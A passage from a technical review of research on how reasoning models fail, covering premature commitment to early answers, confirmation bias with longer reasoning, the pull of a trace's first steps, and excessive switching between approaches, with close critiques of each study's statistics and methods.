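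Prematurely confident traces had more flaws on all four sets of questions. The difference was large for common-sense questions (0.47 flaws per trace versus 0.17) but small for the science questions in GPQA (2.78 versus 2.50). The difference also appeared among common-sense questions that the models answered correctly, so wrong answers alone don't explain it.

The measure counts a trace as prematurely confident when agreement fails to rise, so it would include traces where agreement stays low throughout, even though the model never settled on an answer. The flaw labels are also questionable. In the paper's main example, the question is which idea a man named James might not like. The model writes in its trace that James would probably favour option D, then answers A. This answer is consistent with the reasoning, since D is wrong if James likes it, but Gai and colleagues present it as a contradiction.

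Jo (2026) ran a simpler test in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asking Qwen3-8B whether a user who wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away should walk or drive. Most people know that the user has to drive, because the car must be there. Jo used five versions of the system prompt and collected 210 answers, half of them with the model's thinking mode on.

The model recommended walking in 194 of the 210 answers. Thinking helped little, as the model recommended walking in 94 of 105 answers with it and 100 of 105 without. A limit of 1,024 tokens had at first made thinking mode seem more helpful, because it cut off many traces before they reached an answer. In one typical trace, the model weighs walking speed, weather and effort. It raises the decisive question of where the car is once ("if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..."), then moves on without answering it.

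These answers show that sensible-looking reasoning often fails to correct the mistake, but not that the model chose "walk" before it started reasoning. It could equally have started its reasoning by misreading the question as one about convenience, then carried that misreading forward.

To distinguish these possibilities, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared in the text, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases. On unrelated prompts about topics like recipes and arithmetic, it gave that answer in 4 of 23. It also answered "walk" in five of the six cases where the model ended up recommending driving, which suggests that walking was the default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrode it.

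This evidence is preliminary, as Jo says, and it comes from one question and one small model. The oracle's performance depended heavily on wording. It identified a recommendation to walk that the model was already writing in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in only 2 of 16 when asked an open question. Among the 16 answers that recommended walking, "walk" readings rose from 6 at the start of the response to 10 just before the recommendation, which could be chance (p = 0.34). We therefore can't tell from these data whether the preference existed from the start or grew during the reasoning. Unrelated prompts are also a weak control, because any question about a short trip might produce "walk" readings. The same question about a car wash 30 kilometres away would be a better one.

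### More reasoning about facts

If models argue for their early guesses, letting them reason longer could make their answers worse, especially when they can't work out the answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions without a search engine. They lengthened the reasoning with the models' own effort settings, token budgets, or budget forcing with "Wait". For most models, accuracy didn't rise consistently. Several gave more wrong answers, including gpt-oss-20b, whose share of wrong answers on the SimpleQA benchmark rose by 25 percentage points.

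The prompt allowed gpt-oss-20b to say that it didn't know, and 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined to answer at a lower effort setting. In one trace, it suggests that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", invents supporting details, and then writes that it is fairly sure of the date, which is wrong. Zhao, Hooi and Ng compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

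They also located the first appearance of the final wrong answer in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it came 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort, and at high effort the answer recurred more often afterwards. But high-effort traces were more than eight times as long on average, so the model probably wrote more before naming the wrong answer, and much more after it. For example, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 46 in a low-effort trace of 100 tokens, and at about token 138 in a high-effort trace of 800 tokens. This fits the idea that the extra text mostly supports an existing guess, but it doesn't show that extra effort makes the model guess sooner.

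The lack of improvement in accuracy has a simple explanation, which the team states as an inequality:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

A is the correct answer, R is the model's response, M is the trained model and c is the question. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If training gave the model no information about someone's date of birth, further reasoning cannot supply it. Extra reasoning helped when the model could obtain new information. With a search tool, more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on a set of research questions from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, more reasoning left its accuracy flat and increased its rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

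*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) warns that long traces tend to come from harder questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng avoided this bias by varying the effort on the same questions.

The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *The Future of Facts* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 at low and medium effort. The extra effort had almost no effect on how often either model produced the right fact, but it made the largest GPT-5.4 model more likely to approve answers. That model accepted 90% of correct answers instead of 82%, and rejected 61% of incorrect ones instead of 64%. The effect was weak in the larger Gemini 3 models and reversed in the smallest. These results support the finding on accuracy, but they don't cover when wrong answers appear in a trace or how often they recur.

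Other tests of confirmation bias give mixed results:

- *Failing to Falsify* (2026) used a game in which the player has to discover a hidden rule by testing examples. A biased player tests mainly examples that fit the current guess. Models with thinking mode generally succeeded more often, but not because they tested more examples that could prove them wrong.
- *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested six biases, including confirmation bias and sticking with a failing course of action. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer.
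- *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in nearly every model when new evidence conflicted with an earlier conclusion, but thinking mode suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

Longer reasoning therefore doesn't reliably remove the bias, but the claim that it generally causes or worsens the bias rests mostly on gpt-oss-20b's traces.

### How strongly the first steps bind the rest

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the influence of a trace's opening. The team defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", which usually marks a new approach. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B each wrote 64 traces per question for 60 AIME questions. The team dropped questions that a model always or never solved, then made the model answer right after the first step of each remaining trace.

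When the distilled model's answer after the first step was wrong, its final answer was right much less often, with an average drop in accuracy of 40%. The correlation between first-step and final correctness was 0.60. Some correlation is expected, because keeping a correct answer is easier than finding one after a bad start.

The team therefore also supplied the first step of the reasoning themselves. They took the text of a correct final solution and removed the sentences that stated the answer. In one version, they also changed any remaining instances of the answer by 1 or 10. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. The distilled model was right 94.8% of the time after the version with unchanged numbers and 28.5% after the version with changed numbers. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

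These drops overstate the harm of a bad start, because the intact version practically gives the model the solution. Liao and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with the question alone, in a separate benchmark called LaBoR. It pairs 53 competition questions with flawed first steps by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter relative recovered from these steps. Of the eight models tested, most scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower with the flawed steps than with the question alone, a loss of roughly two to six questions. The strongest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. Two models trained further from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved more questions than it did but lost more from the bad start (9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7).

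Other experiments found somewhat larger effects. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a gap of 19.88 points for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME questions when traces began badly. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on puzzles such as Bridges, in which the player connects numbered islands. They started the model either on a correct partial solution or on a wrong path that didn't yet obviously break the puzzle's rules. The wrong path lowered accuracy by 20.8 points on Bridges and 11.3 on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors (the paper's introduction gives about 11 for both). The correct start covered only about 15% of the solution and didn't noticeably help the model, so most of the difference comes from the wrong path lowering accuracy.

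A judge found premature commitment in 32% of 455 traces of the model's ordinary failures, meaning that the model adopted a provably wrong position and kept it for at least three steps. Maniparambil and colleagues tried 11 prompting strategies on Bridges, including planning instructions and worked examples of recovering from a mistake. None significantly improved accuracy on hard puzzles.

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate, with a "thinking trap" in 89% of 484 failures by four models on hard mathematics problems. A trap is a wrong assumption or unjustified leap that later checks fail to undo. In the paper's wider collection of traces, 44.4% of traps came in the first fifth of the trace. But every failed solution goes wrong somewhere, and the definition excludes only minor slips, so a high percentage is unsurprising. The judge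 that marked the traps was also given the correct answers. The 32% and 89% come from different tasks and definitions, and neither is a general rate of premature commitment.

### Why a model keeps an early answer

The simplest explanation is that a wrong assumption stays in the model's input, and each line that builds on it makes the model more likely to continue in agreement with it. This explanation has the most direct tests. Chen and colleagues cut failed traces just before the wrong assumption and had the model continue from there. With a 20-billion-parameter model, 17.5% of the continuations reached the right answer. Only 6.7% did when they cut at a later point where the model had tried to check itself, which left the wrong assumption in place.

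The model's own text therefore contributed to the failures but can't explain all of them, because more than 80% of continuations still failed without the trap. On such hard questions, the model may lack a better idea or make the same mistake again. A full system that predicted where traps were and restarted before them raised average accuracy by 4.6 points in an 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 1.4 points in the 120-billion-parameter one.

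Pan and colleagues tested the same mechanism without removing any text. While the model wrote its final answer, they shifted some of its attention from the text supporting that answer to relevant parts of the image. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right ones wrong. So for some errors, the model could still use the evidence in the image, but the written reasoning outweighed it.

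Tsui's fine-tuning experiment on the self-correction blind spot suggests that the effect may be stronger when training data rarely shows mistakes being corrected. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tested a related remedy by starting reinforcement learning from the beginnings of failed traces. Accuracy still fell as the misleading beginnings grew longer, but much more slowly than in models with ordinary training. The trained models also gained slightly less from correct beginnings, so they may have become a little too likely to depart from earlier text. Both experiments show that training can reduce the influence of early text, but not how much of the original problem came from a lack of examples of corrected mistakes.

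Rewards could also encourage a model to settle early. Gai and colleagues argue that on hard problems a model seldom writes a trace that builds towards the right answer, so an outcome reward has little good reasoning to reinforce. To counter this, they forced answers at six points in each training trace and measured the share c_k that was correct at each point k. They then adjusted the GRPO advantage:

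new advantage = A − η Σ c_k w_k

The weights w_k are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. If the shares are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the sum is −0.74, so with η = 1 the trace gains 0.74. If the share is the same at every point, the sum is zero, whether the model was always right or never right.

On a hard version of Countdown, a game that depends on search, this method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of the gain came from rewarding failed traces that had passed through a right answer. Accuracy still rose by 24 points when the team adjusted only successful traces, so the reward for confidence clearly matters in this game. Gains elsewhere were smaller, such as 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions.

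A preference for short traces is another possible cause, but the evidence is only indirect. During ordinary training on Countdown, some versions of the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. The training objective favours short answers among the correct ones, a bias that Liu and colleagues identified. This could have pushed the model towards answering at once, but Gai and colleagues didn't test an objective without the bias. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a length penalty, then compare how early each version commits to an answer on questions it gets wrong.

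## Switching approach too often

A model can also fail by dropping an approach that would have worked. In the invented trace, the model switches to algebra when its first method is one pair away from the solution. The switch does little harm because the algebra also works. On a harder problem, a model may leave several workable methods unfinished and end with a guess, a failure researchers call underthinking.

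### Dividing a trace into approaches

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, a study mainly of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen family. They divided each response into "thoughts", stretches of text that each follow one approach. To find the boundaries, they read QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find these expressions in every response and classify each one as a real change of approach or only a habit of style.

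Responses to harder problems contained more thoughts. Wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and had 418% more switches between thoughts, or roughly 1.6 times as many switches per token. Length therefore explains much of the difference in switching, but not all of it. Difficulty could explain the rest, because the comparison pools all the problems in a test.

Frequent switching can also be sensible, because a model that doesn't understand a problem may try one hopeless idea after another and be right to abandon each. To check whether the abandoned ideas were any good, the team used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as judges. Each judge received the problem, the correct answer and one thought, and gave a confidence score for whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it the top score. By this test, over 70% of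 wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, and a notable share of the opening thoughts were correct.

The judges' error rate makes the 70% hard to interpret. On 90 thoughts whose correctness the team already knew, the judges correctly labelled 82.9% of the right ones and 81.8% of the wrong ones, so they labelled about 18% of the wrong ones as right. If a response contains six wrong thoughts and the judges err independently on each, the chance that they label at least one as right is 1 − 0.818⁶, or about 70%. The team's main example response has 25 thoughts in total. The judges' errors within one response are probably related, which would lower the calculated chance, but false positives could still account for much of the result.

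A model may also be unable to finish an approach that it started correctly. One of the judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved 61.4% of the AIME 2024 problems in the team's tests, compared with 38.3% for QwQ-32B-Preview. The judge could therefore complete some approaches that QwQ would have failed to complete even if it had kept going.

### The underthinking score

To measure how much of a wrong response comes after its first good idea, Wang and colleagues define an underthinking score:

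U = (1/N) Σ (1 − t_i / T_i)

N is the number of wrong responses, T_i is the number of tokens in response i, and t_i is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A wrong response with 8,000 tokens whose first correct thought ends at token 2,000 scores 1 − 2,000/8,000 = 0.75. If a response contains no correct thought, t_i equals T_i and the response scores 0, because the model had no good approach to abandon.

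The score doesn't count switches, so a response that has the right idea in its first 2,000 tokens and then spends 6,000 on a single wrong method also scores 0.75. If a judge is wrong about an opening thought, the error can raise the response's score to nearly 1.

Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model and test. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest score, on AIME 2024, and the team takes this as a sign that the model's reasoning stays focused even when it fails. But DeepSeek-R1 got only eight of those 30 problems wrong. In a later test with 32 attempts per problem, the team's figures imply a score of about 0.56 for the same model and problems, so the low score was probably due to chance.

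### Making switches less likely

If models abandon good approaches, discouraging them from switching should raise accuracy. The thought-switching penalty does this during generation, without any training. For the first β tokens of each new thought, it subtracts a constant α from the scores of tokens that signal a switch. The values α = 3 and β = 600 were chosen after trying various settings on older AIME problems.

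Subtracting 3 from a token's score divides its odds by e³, or about 20. If "alternatively" had a 20% chance of coming next, the penalty would reduce it to about 1.2%. The penalty ends after 600 tokens, whereas NoWait acts throughout the trace and also blocks words that introduce rechecks.

The table gives the results with 32 attempts per problem. The last column is the team's published average, which counts correct responses as zero, divided by the share of wrong responses.

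| Model and test | Accuracy | Switch tokens per response | Underthinking score of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 | 0.69 → 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 | 0.51 → 0.49 |
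| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 | 0.56 → 0.52 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but it didn't consistently rise more where switching fell more. QwQ gained most on AIME, where it wrote nearly as many switch tokens as before, and much less on GPQA, where it wrote about a third as many. The responses that remained wrong scored almost as high for underthinking as before. The penalty removed between 4% and 9% of the models' errors, which suggests that switching causes some failures, but it is an imprecise test because it also discourages switches away from bad approaches.

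Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea worked less well. Its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%, and it still wrote 12.0 switch tokens per response. However, the prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have worked against the request to persist.

### Returning to a promising approach

A better method would discourage only the switches that abandon a good idea. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SmartSwitch* with a process reward model, a model trained to rate the steps of a solution. When the reasoning model writes a phrase such as "Alternatively", the software pauses it and the reward model rates the text just before the switch. If the rating is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, adds a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea", and lets the reasoning model continue from there. It does this at most three times per problem.

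In five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points on AIME 2024 and by 10 to 23 points on AIME 2025. The smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the thought-switching penalty.

The software needs to be selective about which approaches it resumes. When it sent the smallest model back at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. Accuracy also depended on the reward model. Three alternatives raised it to between 21.1% and 24.8%, while the one the team adopted raised it to 36.7%.

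The size of the gains is doubtful because it depends on the exact threshold. The table shows each model's accuracy on AIME 2024 without the method (in per cent) and the change at four thresholds (in percentage points).

| Model | Accuracy without SmartSwitch | Change at 0.68 | Change at 0.69 | Change at 0.70 | Change at 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +11.1 | +1.1 |
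| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | −2.2 | −12.2 | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | −3.0 | +0.3 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | −9.3 | −9.3 | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | −6.2 | −6.2 | +7.2 | −6.2 |

With rating cutoffs of 0.69 and 0.71, three of the five models did worse than without SmartSwitch. It is hard to see why a cutoff of 0.70 would separate promising ideas from poor ones when a cutoff 0.01 higher or lower would not. Every SmartSwitch accuracy used to calculate these changes also equals a whole number of correct answers out of 30. The paper reports averaging over 32 attempts per question, which would rarely produce such scores, so they may come from single runs in which each question is worth 3.3 points.

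In a comparison on AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried three other ways of dividing the text before rating it. With these, the gains ranged from 0 to 13 points across the five models, so returning to abandoned ideas probably helps, but by less than the main results suggest.

### Clusters of revisions

The timing of revisions may also help separate useful changes of direction from harmful ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They use "backtrack" for retractions, repeated derivations and re-examined assumptions as well as changes of approach, so their results concern revision in general.

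They treated each line of a trace as a segment and had the same model, with its thinking mode off, score each segment from 0 to 100 for how confident it was that the line was a backtrack. They used this confidence as a measure of severity, but the two can differ because a model can be confident that even a small correction is a backtrack. In one example, a line that ends with "Let me check" scores 15, and a line about a possible error in the model's initial steps scores 70. The team did not check the scores against human labels.

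A segment counts as an event if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Two successive events belong to the same burst if they start no more than 500 words apart, and a burst with at least two events is a cluster. If a trace has events starting at words 1,000, 1,300, 1,700, 4,000, 6,000 and 6,400, the gaps are 300, 400, 2,300, 2,000 and 400 words. The first three events form one burst, the event at 4,000 stands alone, and the last two form another burst, so the trace has two clusters.

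At the middle thresholds (20 to 40), correct traces on AIME 2024 had about 1.8 clusters on average and wrong ones about 4.7. The first event typically came earlier in correct traces, at about word 2,000 rather than word 3,000, so an early correction is not a sign of failure. In the last twentieth of a trace, events made up 4% to 5% of segments in correct traces and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters in all 11 other combinations of model and test examined.

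Wrong traces contain more clusters mainly because they are longer. On AIME 2024, the median correct trace had 5,752 words and the median wrong one 14,898. Dividing each group's average number of clusters by its median length gives roughly 0.3 clusters per 1,000 words in both groups.

Length alone doesn't explain why revisions concentrate near the end, but the pattern doesn't show that late revisions cause failure. A model that has solved the problem usually spends its last lines stating the answer, while one that is still stuck keeps trying. Late clusters would then be a sign of an unsuccessful attempt rather than its cause. The averages also pool all 30 problems from a year, although 100 attempts per problem would be enough to compare right and wrong traces on the same problem.

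Even that comparison couldn't show that late clusters cause failure, because revisions may start to cluster only after a trace has gone wrong. Researchers would have to suppress revisions in half of the continuations from the point where a late cluster begins, then compare the results. The thought-switching penalty comes closest to this, although it acts throughout a trace. It more than halved DeepSeek-R1's switch tokens on AIME but removed only about 4% of its errors. The evidence so far is consistent with late clusters being mostly a sign of a hard or failing attempt and only sometimes the cause of the failure.

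A marker can still be useful for deciding when to stop. Rezazadeh and Davoodi trained a classifier to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer, based on its revisions up to a fixed point. Their policy abandons the traces that look likely to fail. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining traces on AIME 2024, where keeping every trace gives 73.2%.

| Words read | Keep only traces that have ended | Burst classifier | Rate of revisions alone | Traces dropped by the burst classifier |
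|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 21.7% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 73.9% | 76.0% | 42.7% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 26.8% |

The team emphasises the burst classifier's large advantage over a length limit at 2,000 and 5,000 words, but such short limits are weak baselines. The 2,000-word limit removes 99.8% of traces, and its score of 10.0% equals three questions out of 30, so the calculation apparently counts a question with no remaining traces as a failure. Compared with keeping every trace, the burst classifier gained only 0.3 points at 2,000 words and lost 5 points at 5,000. A classifier that used only the number of revisions per 1,000 words did about as well or better. Grouping revisions into bursts adds some statistical information but hardly improves the decision to stop.

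### Switching or starting again

A system that stops a failing trace can use the remaining computation for a fresh attempt. When a model instead switches approach within a trace, the abandoned work stays in its input. This helps if the model can reuse a result or avoid repeating a mistake, but errors in that work can also affect the new approach.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking with repeated independent attempts on Countdown and Sudoku. They trained very small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The backtracking models learned from full records of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to the last choice. The direct models learned only from the steps that led to a solution. In testing, a backtracking model wrote one trace of up to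 4,096 tokens, while a direct model made many independent attempts and succeeded if any of them was right.

The team compared one long trace with several short attempts that used the same number of arithmetic operations, which is stricter than matching them by tokens. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of a trace's length. By the team's formula, the Countdown model needs about 1.4 times as many operations for one trace of 4,096 tokens as for eight attempts of 512 tokens.

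With equal computation, independent attempts outperformed backtracking at every budget in Countdown, but backtracking did better in Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to search depth. Their Countdown problems use four numbers and three operations, while their hard Sudoku puzzles have 50 to 60 empty cells. A model that makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step would complete three steps correctly in 73% of attempts but 50 steps in only 0.5%. In the longer puzzle, a fresh attempt discards dozens of correct choices to undo one wrong one.

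The team tested this explanation by changing the depth of both games. They made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so the player had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The direct model's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which reduced the backtracking model's advantage at 38 million parameters, although the results at 17 million were unclear.

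The training examples also differed in quality. The search program solved 57% of Countdown puzzles and about 98% of Sudoku puzzles. In Countdown, the backtracking model copied the program's inefficient search order and stopped improving at larger sizes, while the direct model often found a solution in fewer than ten attempts. The search records also spelled out every step. When the team removed one step from the Countdown records, so that the model had to do that step without writing it down, the backtracking model performed about as well as the direct one.

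After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the Countdown backtracking model rose to nearly 70%, well above the program it had learned from. The direct model became much better on its first attempt, at about 42%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them added little. This helps reconcile the direct model's earlier win with the finding by Cai and colleagues that examples with one backtrack were best for Countdown. Cai and colleagues measured accuracy after reinforcement learning, while the direct model's clear win came before it and relied on many attempts.

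The test favors independent attempts because it assumes a perfect checker, which other tasks often lack. In Countdown, a program can immediately tell whether an expression hits the target. Choosing the direct model's most common solution instead gave about the same accuracy as a single attempt. When answers are hard to check, extra attempts may produce a correct one that nobody can identify.

### Permission to undo a move

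Large reasoning models don't necessarily benefit from being able to go back, even in a puzzle with a long sequence of choices. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 500 of the 1,000 grid puzzles in the Spatial-Gym environment. The model draws a path from start to end while obeying rules, such as passing through certain dots or separating cells of different colours. It chooses one legal move at a time and, in one version, can also undo moves. Undoing a move changes the state of the puzzle, whereas a revision in a trace only adds text.

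Without the option to undo, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 16.0% of the puzzles, compared with 98% for humans. Allowing undoing raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b by 5.8 points and that of OLMo 3.1 32B by 1.8.

Being able to undo moves helped every model reach the end of the path more often. R1 Distill 32B reached it in 88% of puzzles instead of 50%, and gpt-oss-120b in 94% instead of 85%. But many of these paths broke the rules. Paths also became shorter on average, although the rules often require a detour.

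Kaesberg and colleagues explain the split between weak and strong models using a simple program that always takes the shortest path and ignores the rules. It solves 6.4% of the puzzles. If undoing moves leads models towards shorter paths, it should bring their accuracy closer to 6.4%, raising it for models below that level and lowering it for models above. The explanation fits the direction of the changes, but the team didn't test it, for example by rewarding longer paths.

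The strong models also seldom used the option. For gpt-oss-120b, the median number of steps was about 1.2 times the length of the final path, compared with 2.2 times for Magistral Small, one of the weaker models. The team suggests that training rewards confident answers, so strong models commit to their early moves. The experiment doesn't test this conjecture, because it doesn't compare different kinds of training. The conjecture also doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b lost so much accuracy when it undid so few steps. Being able to undo steps may have changed how it planned its path.

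### Too early and too often in the same model

The same model can commit too early and switch too often. A misleading first step greatly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME questions in Liao and colleagues' experiments, and its failed AIME traces also contain the repeated late revisions described above. DeepSeek-R1 often settles on the answer to a recall question before it starts reasoning, but it changes approach many times in its wrong answers to competition mathematics problems.

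Both failures can occur in one trace, because a model can change its method while keeping a wrong assumption. If it misreads the question, it may try five methods on the misread version and abandon each when the result looks odd. Liao and colleagues ended the first step at the first "Alternatively", so the traces that stayed wrong after a bad first step contained at least the wording of a switch. Commitment time would help to tell such cases apart, because a switch no longer changes the outcome once the final answer has taken a lasting lead. But the studies of commitment and of switching used different traces, so their results can't show how often the two failures occur together.

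The type of task seems to affect which failure is more common. Early commitment is easiest to see when a plausible answer comes immediately, as in recall questions or the question about walking to the car wash. Excessive switching is easiest to see in competition mathematics, where a problem suggests several methods and none gives a quick result. On easy problems, most revision consists of rechecking an answer the model already has. Long puzzles can involve both failures, because a wrong early move may look harmless for many steps while the model changes its plan for the rest.

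Fixing one failure can therefore make the other worse, because a penalty on switching keeps a model on a bad approach longer, and a prompt to reconsider can interrupt a good one. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that forced reconsideration helped more when entropy was high, but high entropy doesn't show whether the model should switch approaches or finish the current one.

A rule for choosing between them would have to compare the chance of success with the cost. Suppose the current approach has a chance p₁ of working and needs c₁ more tokens, while a new approach has a chance p₂ and needs c₂. If the two succeed or fail independently and the model can recognise a correct result, trying the current approach first costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ tokens on average, and trying the new one first costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The model should persist when

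p₁ / c₁ > p₂ / c₂

If the current approach has a 30% chance of succeeding and needs 1,000 more tokens, and a new one has a 50% chance and needs 4,000, persisting first uses 3,800 tokens on average and switching first uses 4,500. The model should persist even though the new approach is more likely to succeed.

Existing methods estimate only parts of this. The thought-switching penalty gives every approach the same 600 tokens, however promising it is. SmartSwitch rates the current approach, but not the alternative or how long either would take. The calculation also fails if both approaches rest on the same mistaken assumption, because then both will fail. In that case, the model needs to recheck that assumption or start again from the question.

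Researchers could estimate whether a model should switch approach by stopping a trace just before an "alternatively" and sampling separate sets of continuations that finish the current method, switch to another, or start afresh. The success rate and average length of each set would show which choice was best at that point. A scorer trained on this data would predict whether that particular model can complete an approach, which matters because a good opening is worth pursuing only if the model can finish it.
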